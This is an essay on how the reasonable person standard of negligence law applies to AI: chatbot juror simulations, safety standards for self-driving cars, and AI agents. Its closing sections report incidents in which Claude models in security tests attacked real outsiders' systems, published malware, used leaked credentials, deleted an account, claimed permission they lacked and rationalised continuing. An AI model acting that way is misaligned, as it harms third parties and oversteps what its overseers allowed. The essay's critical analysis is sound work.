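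The sizes of the effects match much less well. Custom affected the models' ratings about twice as much as it affected people's, and cost affected them about four times as much. The effect of custom was about 4.5 times that of cost for people but only 2.2 times for the models, so the models are somewhat closer to the economists than people are.

One explanation is that the models have absorbed cost-benefit reasoning from legal and economic writing. Arbel also suggests that people may be slightly sensitive to cost, and that Jaeger had too few participants to detect it. Jaeger's second experiment is weak evidence against this, because it also found no effect, despite having more participants and a much wider gap between costs and benefits. Telling a model to answer as an ordinary person reduced the effect of cost by about a third, which seems to favor the first explanation. But it also increased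 the already large effect of custom.

Arbel found a similar mismatch in a study of consent. A customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about the points or about what the product is. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet also thought he had consented more when the clerk told that lie. Seven of the eight models tested reproduced this pattern. But on a seven-point scale of consent, the models' average for the lie about the points was 2.42, while people's was 4.72.

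Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than how much it matters. That may be enough for a lawyer deciding whether to emphasize an industry's custom or the low price of a precaution, but not for a landlord who wants to know how many hours' notice to give before entering a flat.

### Twenty-five quantities

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for such amounts directly. They took Tobia's 13 questions and added 12 more, including how long a police traffic stop should take and how long a 12-year-old can stay home alone. They asked about half of their 500 human participants for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. They also asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question.

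Most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's answers. On 19 questions the models' answers tended to be significantly higher or lower than people's, but the tendency was very strong on only four. Two of those four concerned safety spending and immigrant detention, where the differences would matter a great deal to anyone setting a standard.

| Quantity | Median, people | Median, models | Typical deviation, people | Typical deviation, models |
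|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The typical deviation is the median distance between the answers and their median. A carmaker that spent 6 percent of its profits on extra safety features would meet the median model's standard but fall far short of the median person's. Patel and colleagues write that no average or median from the models is wildly different from the human one, which is hard to accept when the model and human figures for the length of a detention differ by a factor of nine.

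They also doubt that the models could have found answers to these questions in their training data, the way they could find the minimum age for a US senator. For some questions, this doubt seems hasty. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and the median model answer on detention was 90 days. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and nearly all the model answers on notice were 24 hours. The models may have been recalling these rules, which would be sensible when answering a legal question but would be little evidence of how ordinary people judge.

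The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from that of people's answers on 20 of the 25 questions, and was usually narrower. Of the 22 questions for which the paper lists typical deviations, the models varied less than people on 13, more on five and equally on four. At least half of the models' answers priced a permit for a demonstration in a park at exactly $50, while people's answers typically differed from their median by $75. The clearest exception was how far a used car's odometer reading may be from its true mileage, where the typical deviation was 2,000 miles for the models and 100 for people. The models also varied more on the length of detention, with half of their answers at least 60 days away from 90 days.

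### Whose line the models draw

Patel and colleagues see a tendency in the models to favor the government and companies. The models allowed longer detentions, traffic stops and waits for trial than people did. They let employers bar former employees from working for competitors for a median of 12 months, while people allowed six. But the researchers had not designed the questions to test for this tendency, and several answers do not fit it. The models tended to set lower limits than people did on how much cities could charge for a demonstration permit, how much builders could add to an agreed price and how many data breaches technology companies could have.

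The researchers also compared the models with different groups of participants, treating each group's 25 answers as a profile. Every company's models had profiles closer to those of men than of women, of white than of non-white participants, of people aged 45 or over than of younger people, and of people with at least a bachelor's degree than of those with less education.

The differences are small, however. The paper's figures imply that a simulated set of answers from the more educated group would match the models better than one from the less educated group about 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For men and women, the figure is about 53 percent. The differences are statistically significant, but the tests count simulated comparisons, and researchers can generate any number of those without surveying anyone new. The human groups mostly agreed with one another,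 differing significantly on only three of the 25 questions, so few questions could show whether the models matched one group better than another.

Even a slight lean matters because it is in the direction that critics of the "reasonable man" would predict. Arbel expects models to favor majority views because they learn to predict the most common patterns in text, and developers then adjust them to suit general preferences. If many courts consulted the same model, it would bring the same lean to all of them, whereas a prejudiced juror affects only one case. Arbel recommends also asking models to answer as members of minority groups, but warns that this can produce stereotypes and cannot replace asking the people concerned.

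### Quick answers to bare questions

Patel and colleagues told the models, "Don't provide any reasoning or thinking". Their human participants also answered quickly, averaging less than seven minutes for the whole survey. But jurors deliberate, and many current models reason before answering. It's hard to predict how reasoning would change the models' answers. A model might consider why tenants want notice and give a more flexible answer, or it might recall the California rule more reliably.

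Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. They found that requiring the models to give reasons had little effect on their answers. This is indirect evidence about how models judge reasonableness, because the cases were about conflicts between legal rules and justice. A model can also give reasons for an answer without having used reasoning to reach it.

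The questions also left out nearly all the circumstances that usually decide what is reasonable. Twenty-four hours' notice may be a good answer when the question says only that a landlord wants to make repairs. A better test would be whether the answer drops to almost nothing when water is coming through the ceiling. The comparison with people is fair because they answered the same questions, but it shows little about how well models would judge an actual dispute.

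Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), a paper on legal interpretation, describes a study that reworded each of five contract questions 2,000 times and found models unreliable, in ways that varied by model. Arbel therefore wants courts to disclose the model, the prompt and any personas they use, so that the parties can try alternatives.

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones, so the particular medians may already be out of date. More capable models will not necessarily be closer to lay opinion, since they might move toward expert opinion instead. A model's information about social norms also stops at the date of its training data, which is a limitation if jurors' standards change with common practice.

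### Why disagreement matters

Uniform answers have some advantages. Tindal rejected Menlove's test because it would vary from person to person, and some of the variation among jurors is surely just noise. Katz and Zamir also found that models varied far less than people, and they consider consistency generally a virtue, though one with shortcomings. In an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner, Richard Posner's son, described an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no errors, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes.

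Those rules gave checkable answers. The question of whether a landlord's 20 hours' notice is enough has no such answer, and American jurors are supposed to apply their community's values to it. Suppose that out of a hundred people, 30 consider 12 hours' notice enough, 40 require 24 hours and 30 require 48. A landlord who gave 20 hours would have the support of 30 people, and one who gave 30 hours would have the support of 70. If a hundred model sessions all answer 24 hours, the first landlord would appear to have no support and the second to have everyone's, which would make two arguable cases look obvious.

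This is a problem for one of the main uses Arbel proposes. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a judge dismissed a claim to a fighter jet that a television advertisement had offered in exchange for Pepsi points. She held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel suggests that a simulated survey of the teenagers the advertisement targeted could have tested that conclusion. But an American judge may decide such a question without a jury only if reasonable minds could not differ, so she needs to know whether a sizable minority disagrees. A judge who relied on a model that gives the typical answer nearly every time would be more likely to dismiss cases that a jury should hear. The problem would be even worse under Miller's union rule, which in effect lets the most lenient juror decide the case.

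Models may have information about how much people disagree even when their own answers vary little. Patel and colleagues asked for one reasonable amount and used no personas. A person who knew how opinion varied might still answer that question with the same middle figure every time. Twenty answers from one model are also more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people. A fairer test would ask models to predict how widely people's answers vary.

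Models can be good at predicting average opinion. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate various behaviors are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They then asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings, and three newer models did better than at least 96 percent of participants. The comparison favors the models, because the participants were giving their own views rather than predicting other people's. It also doesn't test whether models can predict how much opinions vary. Arbel cites research by Bisbee and colleagues which found that simulated survey answers can be close to average opinion and still get the distribution of opinions wrong.

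Asking several models would not solve the problem. Strimling and colleagues found that when one model rated a behavior too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. For example, three of the four models they tested underestimated how appropriate people think it is to read in church, perhaps because they did not account for people reading hymns and prayers there.

Uniform answers could also change the standard. If many landlords ask a chatbot how much notice to give and it tells them all 24 hours, that figure may become the custom, and jurors give custom a lot of weight. A legislature can also set the figure at 24 hours, but then tenants know who chose it and can campaign for a different one.

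## Automated driving and the careful and competent human driver

Parliament has openly set a standard that self-driving vehicles in Great Britain will have to meet, though it defined the standard by comparison with human drivers and gave no figure. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of the principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. British criminal law already used this comparison, treating driving as careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

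Meeting one aim does not guarantee meeting the other. A vehicle that drives better than the average motorist but worse than a careful one could make the roads safer and still miss the first aim. A careful vehicle could miss the second if it were so cheap and convenient that people traveled much more. The second aim therefore covers how much people drive, which negligence law mostly ignores, as Shavell pointed out.

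### Equivalent or higher

The government published a draft statement on June 17, 2026, in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft sets it at "equivalent to". This is a standard of good-enough driving, because a vehicle that could easily be safer than a careful driver would not have to be. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher one, and that inventing one would delay vehicles that it expects to make the roads safer. It also points out that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

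Most of the draft's ten principles describe behavior. Vehicles should follow traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and act in ways that other road users can predict. The draft sets no numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results, police collision records are unreliable in some regions, and collision figures become available only after a vehicle is on the road. Members of the public who took part in six government-commissioned workshops also described careful driving by what drivers do, and hardly ever by how often they crash.

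Behavior still needs a benchmark. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering judging lane-keeping systems against a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. That standard is easier to picture than "careful and competent", and presumably much stricter than the ordinary driving test. The British draft has no benchmark this specific, so officials will have to decide whether a car that waits a long time at a junction is careful or just slow.

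The consultation closed on September 9, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The firm expects the whole regime to be in place in the second half of 2027. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have put a final statement before Parliament. Both Houses have to approve the first statement, and the Secretary of State cannot authorize any vehicle until it takes effect.

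### A driver who takes 1.15 seconds

The United Nations has tried to define careful driving in numbers. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometers per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. Some requirements are simple rules, such as one in Lexploria's copy of the original text that a car traveling at 60 must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 meters, behind the vehicle in front. In situations that the specific rules do not cover, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

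An annex uses a simulated driver to work out what such a driver could do. When a slower car starts moving into the lane ahead, the simulated driver notices once that car has drifted 0.375 meters from the center of its own lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge that there is a risk, and takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is a hard emergency stop. Any collision this driver would have avoided counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too.

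For example, suppose the automated car is traveling at 60 kilometers per hour and the other car at 20, so the gap closes at 11.1 meters per second. The gap shrinks by 12.8 meters before the simulated driver touches the brake, by 6.2 meters while the braking builds up, and by 5.1 meters before the two speeds match, for a total of about 24 meters. Under this model, the system has to avoid a car that cuts in 30 meters ahead, but a collision with one that cuts in 20 meters ahead counts as unpreventable. A simulated driver who reacted half a second later would need about 30 meters. The choice of reaction time therefore determines which collisions the public has to accept.

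A manufacturer can check its system against these numbers before anyone gets hurt. Critics of reasonable care say negligence law offers no such advance check. But the benchmarks cover only three types of situation: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking hard. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that even in these situations, the simulated driver can perform differently in a recorded traffic situation than in the simplified version engineers use for testing.

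It is also unclear how closely the simulated driver resembles a careful person. The regulation now includes a second model, whose driver starts braking gently as a risk develops. When researchers tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, one of the models generally braked later than the real drivers had. This suggests the benchmark is lenient, since nobody had picked those drivers for being careful. But drivers who reacted too late would have crashed, so a collection of near-crashes would exclude them.

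### Back from numbers to arguments

In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The British government expects the new regulation, number 185, to come into force in early 2027. It keeps the competent and careful driver as a standard but relies much less on fixed numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft from January, explains that manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. They do not have to reach any single performance figure.

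According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance drafted for the new rules describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they have interpreted the concept, and no approach is presumed to be better than the others.

This is a little like the freedom English law gives doctors, who may follow any responsible school of thought that withstands logical analysis. It makes sense for vehicles that have to handle whole cities, because nobody could specify a reaction time for every situation they might meet. But a doctor needs the support of other doctors, whereas a manufacturer may be defending an interpretation it devised for its own product. Much will depend on how willing approval authorities are to reject a well-written argument.

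### Careful on the whole, or at every moment

In their work on British law, the Law Commissions suggested three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

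The average driver is the easiest to measure, but even that is harder than it seems. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, contrast a hypothetical new automated car on empty city streets in good weather with the statistically average driver, who is in a 12-year-old car, sometimes in snow and sometimes drunk. Risk also depends on the type of road. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type as on the safest.

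An automated car can also be safer than the average car even if its computer drives worse than a person. In another of their examples, automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car is slightly more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person at the wheel.

The careful driver standard avoids some of these problems, but "careful driver" has two meanings. It could mean someone who is usually careful but whose attention sometimes wanders, or someone who is careful at every moment. Negligence law uses the second meaning. A good driver who looks at her phone for two seconds and hits a cyclist has breached her duty, however careful she was for the rest of the year. Nobody drives for a year without a lapse, so a machine that always met the legal standard would be more careful than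 any human driver.

The American driverless taxi company Waymo uses a similar comparator. It compares its system's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Waymo can't give a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The British draft may run into the same difficulty, since it calls for comparisons that reflect drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules. Care also involves more than attention. A careful driver leaves enough room behind the car in front not to need quick reactions, which an alert driver may not do.

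### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with human drivers' crashes in police records for the same areas. The comparison gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
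|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row depends on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because the national rate that Koopman and Widen give, one death per 74 million miles, implies only about four over Waymo's total distance. The human rate for injuries includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32 percent of injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

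These figures cover surface streets but not freeways, pool many versions of the software, and do not adjust for time of day. However, new safety equipment does not seem to explain much of the result. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

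Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. How they compare with a careful driver depends on how much safer careful drivers are than average ones. Waymo's cars would be much safer than careful drivers if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, but less safe if careful drivers had a tenth as many. Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case, not this crash comparison, to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

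### Comparing with the best

One could also compare each system with the best one available, much as the law already expects an experienced trucker to use his special knowledge. That test could fail a system much safer than human drivers. If human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, the best system has 1.0 and its nearest rival has 1.2, the rival would fail even though it would prevent nearly as many crashes as the best system.

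Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries on the roads, proposed in June 2026 that an automated driving system should be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial deployment. It should also be no worse than them in any single environment where it operates. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by someone who contributed to the proposal, argues that regulators have set the right standard when some systems can meet it and others can't. The review also suggests that Waymo already meets this one. That seems too generous, because the rule covers injuries and crashes as well as deaths, and an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo only between five and six times safer by that measure.

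A demanding threshold may also lead to more deaths while companies work toward it. The review describes a 2017 model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars that were only somewhat better than human drivers saved more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75 or 90 percent improvement. The proposal would let systems that are two or four times safer operate in supervised pilots. That seems a reasonable compromise, although limiting a car that is four times safer to a small pilot still leaves most of its potential passengers with human drivers.

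### A line through everyone's record

In *Reasonable AI* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injury more often than humans and AI systems, taken together, do when engaged in the same activity. He compares the system with this whole group, not with an imagined careful driver or the best machine. Comparing AI only with people would, he argues, set too low a bar, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible because there are too few systems.

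Suppose humans drive 900 million miles at 4 crashes per million, and AI systems drive 100 million at 2. The humans have 3,600 crashes and the AI systems 200, which makes 3,800 crashes over a billion miles, or 3.8 per million. Any system with a higher rate than that is negligent. If the rates stay the same and AI does more of the driving, the line falls:

| Human miles | AI miles | Total crashes | Line, per million miles |
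|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 100 million | 3,800 | 3.8 |
| 500 million | 500 million | 3,000 | 3.0 |
| 100 million | 900 million | 2,200 | 2.2 |

A system with 2.5 crashes per million miles would pass in the first two rows and fail in the third, even though its crash rate had not changed. Diamantis considers this an advantage, because the law would require more as AI improved and spread. The standard changes with common conduct, much as jurors' judgments seem to, but anyone with the data can calculate this standard.

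A company can't make its system count as reasonable by driving enough miles to raise the average crash rate. A system's rate is above the combined rate exactly when it is above the rate of everyone else, so including its own miles never changes the result of the comparison. Location matters more, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, according to Waymo's benchmarks. A system with 3 could therefore be reasonable in San Francisco and negligent in Phoenix.

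Diamantis also claims that the standard encourages companies to release all the systems that make people safer overall, and only those. Whether it does depends on whose driving a new system replaces. When the line is at 3.0 crashes per million, a system with 3.5 would count as negligent even if it replaced only human drivers and so prevented crashes. A system with 2.9 would pass even if it took its passengers from AI services with 2 and so added crashes. The claim holds if a new system replaces a representative mix of the driving already on the road, which seems unlikely for a taxi service in a city that already has an AI taxi service.

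Once AI did all the driving, the line for liability would be the average of the AI systems, so "negligent" would mean little more than "worse than average". Unless all the systems were equally good, some would be worse than average. The makers of those systems would be liable for every injury the systems caused, even if the systems were many times safer than human drivers had ever been.

A deeper problem is that the line does not depend on how much it would cost to do better. Suppose a company whose cars have 2 crashes per million miles discovers a fault that causes a tenth of those crashes and could be fixed at almost no cost. With the line at 3.8, the company could leave the fault in place and owe its victims no compensation. Under Hand's formula, that would plainly be negligent, and Bradley's objection to satisficing applies here too.

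### Running a red light

In Corporate Crime Reporter's 2024 interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that there would be no liability if a self-driving car with a better overall record than the baseline malfunctioned and killed someone.

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think a good average safety record should not excuse a particular careless act. They imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer has encouraged. A human driver who ran the light and killed the pedestrian would almost certainly be negligent, and might be charged with negligent homicide. A court would not ask how many red lights the driver had stopped at before. Koopman and Widen argue that even saving a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide.

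They also object that an average hides who gets hurt. Deaths might fall by half while every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus. They accept that automated cars should be at least as safe overall as human drivers, but do not think that is enough. The "no worse in any single environment" part of the Families for Safe Streets proposal addresses a similar worry, though it is hard to apply. Changing Lanes points out that safer cars leave fewer deaths to count, and that a single accident in a small area could be bad luck. The review suggests instead counting injuries, insurance claims and illegal maneuvers, even those that hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

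In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a legal fiction, the "computer driver", that would let courts judge a car's driving as they judge a person's. The manufacturer would be responsible for the computer driver. States could then decide who pays after a crash, as they do with human drivers, even though the driver is now equipment of the kind that federal regulators oversee.

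One objection is that judging single acts leaves the standard too vague until after the accident. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* argues that for machines, someone has to turn reasonableness into guidance in advance, or every crash will become evidence that the system should have been more careful. This objection is weak in the red-light example, because the rule existed before the crash. It is stronger in another case Koopman and Widen describe, based on a real robotaxi accident. A robotaxi turned across the path of a speeding car, expecting that car to turn as its lane required. When the other car kept going straight, the robotaxi stopped in front of it. Koopman and Widen fault the robotaxi for not waiting. They may well be right, but knowing about the collision makes that much easier to see.

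Another reply is that liability for individual mistakes would slow down a technology that saves lives. This is a large part of why Diamantis opposes strict liability. But the safer a system is, the less this should matter. If Waymo had to pay for every injury crash its cars were in, including those that other drivers caused, it would still pay for fewer than a fifth as many crashes as human drivers have over the same distance. The worry is more serious if juries award much larger sums against companies than against motorists, which is quite possible, given the evidence that people hold companies to a higher standard.

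Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, negligence depends on how the computer drives, so a company could be called negligent over one rare error even if its engineers did everything that careful engineers would do. That might also seem unfair, but the reasons for holding a learner like Mrs. Weston to the ordinary standard apply equally well to a computer.

Averages and single acts are also useful for different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to allow thousands of cars on the roads needs to know how many people they are likely to hurt, and one bad maneuver is weak evidence of that unless it reveals a fault that the whole fleet shares. To decide whether to compensate an injured pedestrian, a court needs to know what happened in that particular incident. The British plans use both kinds of evidence. Officials will examine a vehicle's behavior before authorizing it and may do so again after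 an incident, while the government's annual reports will assess whether the roads have become safer overall.

Families for Safe Streets would avoid the dispute in smaller cases by making companies pay up to a set amount whether or not they were at fault. Above that amount, courts would presume the company was liable but let it show otherwise, so they would still need a driver to compare the company with.

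## AI agents judged by what a reasonable person would do

Regulators can compare a self-driving car with a human driver because both do the same job on the same roads. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves, do many different jobs, some of which affect other people's property and data. A standard for judging them therefore has to be very adaptable. The reasonable person standard is an obvious candidate because courts have already applied it to farmers, landlords and learner drivers.

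### Reasonable conduct as a target for models

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that researchers should make reasonable conduct an explicit goal when they build and test models. Rane sees intelligence and reasonableness as separate qualities and argues that most research concentrates on intelligence. Researchers count a model's errors but rarely study what kind they are. If an assistant confuses two hotels with similar names and books the wrong one, anyone could understand the mistake and correct it. Booking every room in the hotel is a much stranger mistake, even for an assistant that makes fewer mistakes overall.

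Rane distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. A history of erratic behavior does not excuse a model or the people responsible for it, just as limited intelligence did not excuse Menlove. Rane also discusses United Novelty Co. v. Daniels (1949), in which a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat was not. Rane, like Choi, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that behave unpredictably.

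In that case the court judged the company's conduct, not the rat's. Rane's proposal covers the conduct of both models and the people who use them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin explain how the two are connected. Liability often depends on what somebody knew or intended, so a company might escape it by using a program that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to hold AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and to make the people and organizations behind the programs responsible when the programs fall short.

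An objective standard avoids the question of what a model believes, but the evidence available to the model still matters. Menlove had received five weeks of warnings, whereas the waterworks company had little reason to expect a flood. Investigators can often read all the evidence a model had when it acted. Unlike the court in Menlove's case, they can also change that evidence and run the model again from the same point.

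Rane would not apply the standard everywhere. Programs that play Go or predict protein structures are useful because they find solutions people would not. Rane thinks reasonable conduct should be only a minimum when police rely on algorithms. Ideas of what is reasonable also vary from place to place. Developers in the United States might build a system to spot poachers in drone footage of African parks without considering that some armed people near the boundary are farmers protecting their livestock.

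### What developers ask for

Developers have started to publish their own standards of conduct for models. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways Claude differs from a human. This standard is higher than ordinary care. The doctor in *Bolam* needed only the ordinary skill of a competent doctor and did not have to be highly ethical. Anthropic also tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is not real, and to think about what would be at stake if it were real.

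OpenAI reorganized its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Taken alone, minimizing harm would be far stricter than reasonable care, because a shop that minimized falls would close whenever it rained. But faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the document, and models are supposed to serve what people value within firm boundaries. OpenAI therefore seems to expect some weighing of harm against usefulness, but it doesn't clearly indicate that ordinary care would be enough.

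Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is stricter on a few points. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Negligence law gives people more freedom, since courts sometimes excuse a person for breaking a safety rule when following it would have been more dangerous. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

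All three companies therefore ask for more than ordinary care in at least some respects. But each company chooses its own standard and can easily write down a high one. Whether a model meets even the ordinary standard depends on how it behaves.

### Seven runs on the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyzes incidents in which several Claude models fell short of what a reasonable person would do during Anthropic's pre-release security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access to the real internet. The instructions also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. In seven runs, which made up four incidents, models entered or attacked systems belonging to real outsiders.

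When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, it treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly described the internet as simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. In a fuller analysis, it found recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

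Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. The repository removed the software within an hour.

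Mythos 5 could recognize much of the evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said so about only 1 percent. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the rest were real. The truck driver in *Dakter* had to use what he knew about stopping distances, and by the same principle a model that can recognize a real system should use that ability when it matters.

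### What a careful professional would have done

If a client tells a human security tester that a practice network has no internet connection, the tester can reasonably believe it at first. He might still believe it after noticing something odd, because some practice networks imitate parts of the internet. The same belief was more excusable in Mythos 5, because many of its training tasks took place in simulations. But the client's statement becomes much weaker evidence once the tester can reach services that should be out of reach. A careful tester would stop and ask the client before publishing anything that could harm a stranger's computer. If nobody answered, he would report what he had found and leave the exercise unfinished.

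Stopping was worthwhile even by the model's own estimates. Anthropic paused a copy of the run shortly after the model had settled on its plan and asked how likely it was that the target was real. The model answered 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent, or less. Suppose that stopping would have wasted $500 of time and computing, and that an attack on real strangers would have cost them $100,000. The expected loss from continuing is then $5,000 at 5 percent and $1,000 at 1 percent. Continuing would have been justified only if the model was more than 99.5 percent sure that the target was simulated. These amounts are invented, but $500 is probably too high, because Anthropic could have repeated the test and would have learned about the faulty configuration sooner.

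The other legal tests lead to the same conclusion. Lord Reid would hardly have called a 5 percent risk extremely small, and a cost of a few hundred dollars is not grossly disproportionate to that risk. The incident therefore doesn't show whether reasonable care is a maximizing duty, because almost any version of the duty would require a precaution this cheap.

Anthropic calls the model's assessment of its situation "negligent", partly because the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The word may be too mild, because at one point the model wrote that publishing the software in the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, and then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. A person who notices a danger and goes ahead without a good reason is reckless, which the law usually treats as worse than negligent.

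It's hard to know whether the model noticed the danger in the way a person would. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs in its internal activity that it doubted its own statements, and found only weak ones. Menlove's test of honest belief would make the whole assessment depend on whether the model noticed the danger, but under an objective test it's enough that the evidence did not justify the conclusion.

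### Three other ways to fall short

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. When asked in a replay whether it had permission, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had given permission and whether this covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none. This is perhaps the clearest breach of the ordinary standard, since a careful professional would have considered those questions before touching the system.

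An unreleased research model was more careful at first. Its assigned target had shut down, and the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. The evidence was somewhat mixed, but the model wrongly concluded that it was in a replica and broke into a stranger's system. It eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Stopping looks like good judgment in that run, but when Anthropic replayed it from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

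An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed. It tried the command seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system and read someone's personal information. A person whose resignation letter goes unanswered has a grievance but can still do nothing while waiting, and so could the model. But the testers were at fault for the failed command. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it took that option every time, within four turns of finding that its target had shut down.

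The replays also show what kind of information changed the models' conduct:

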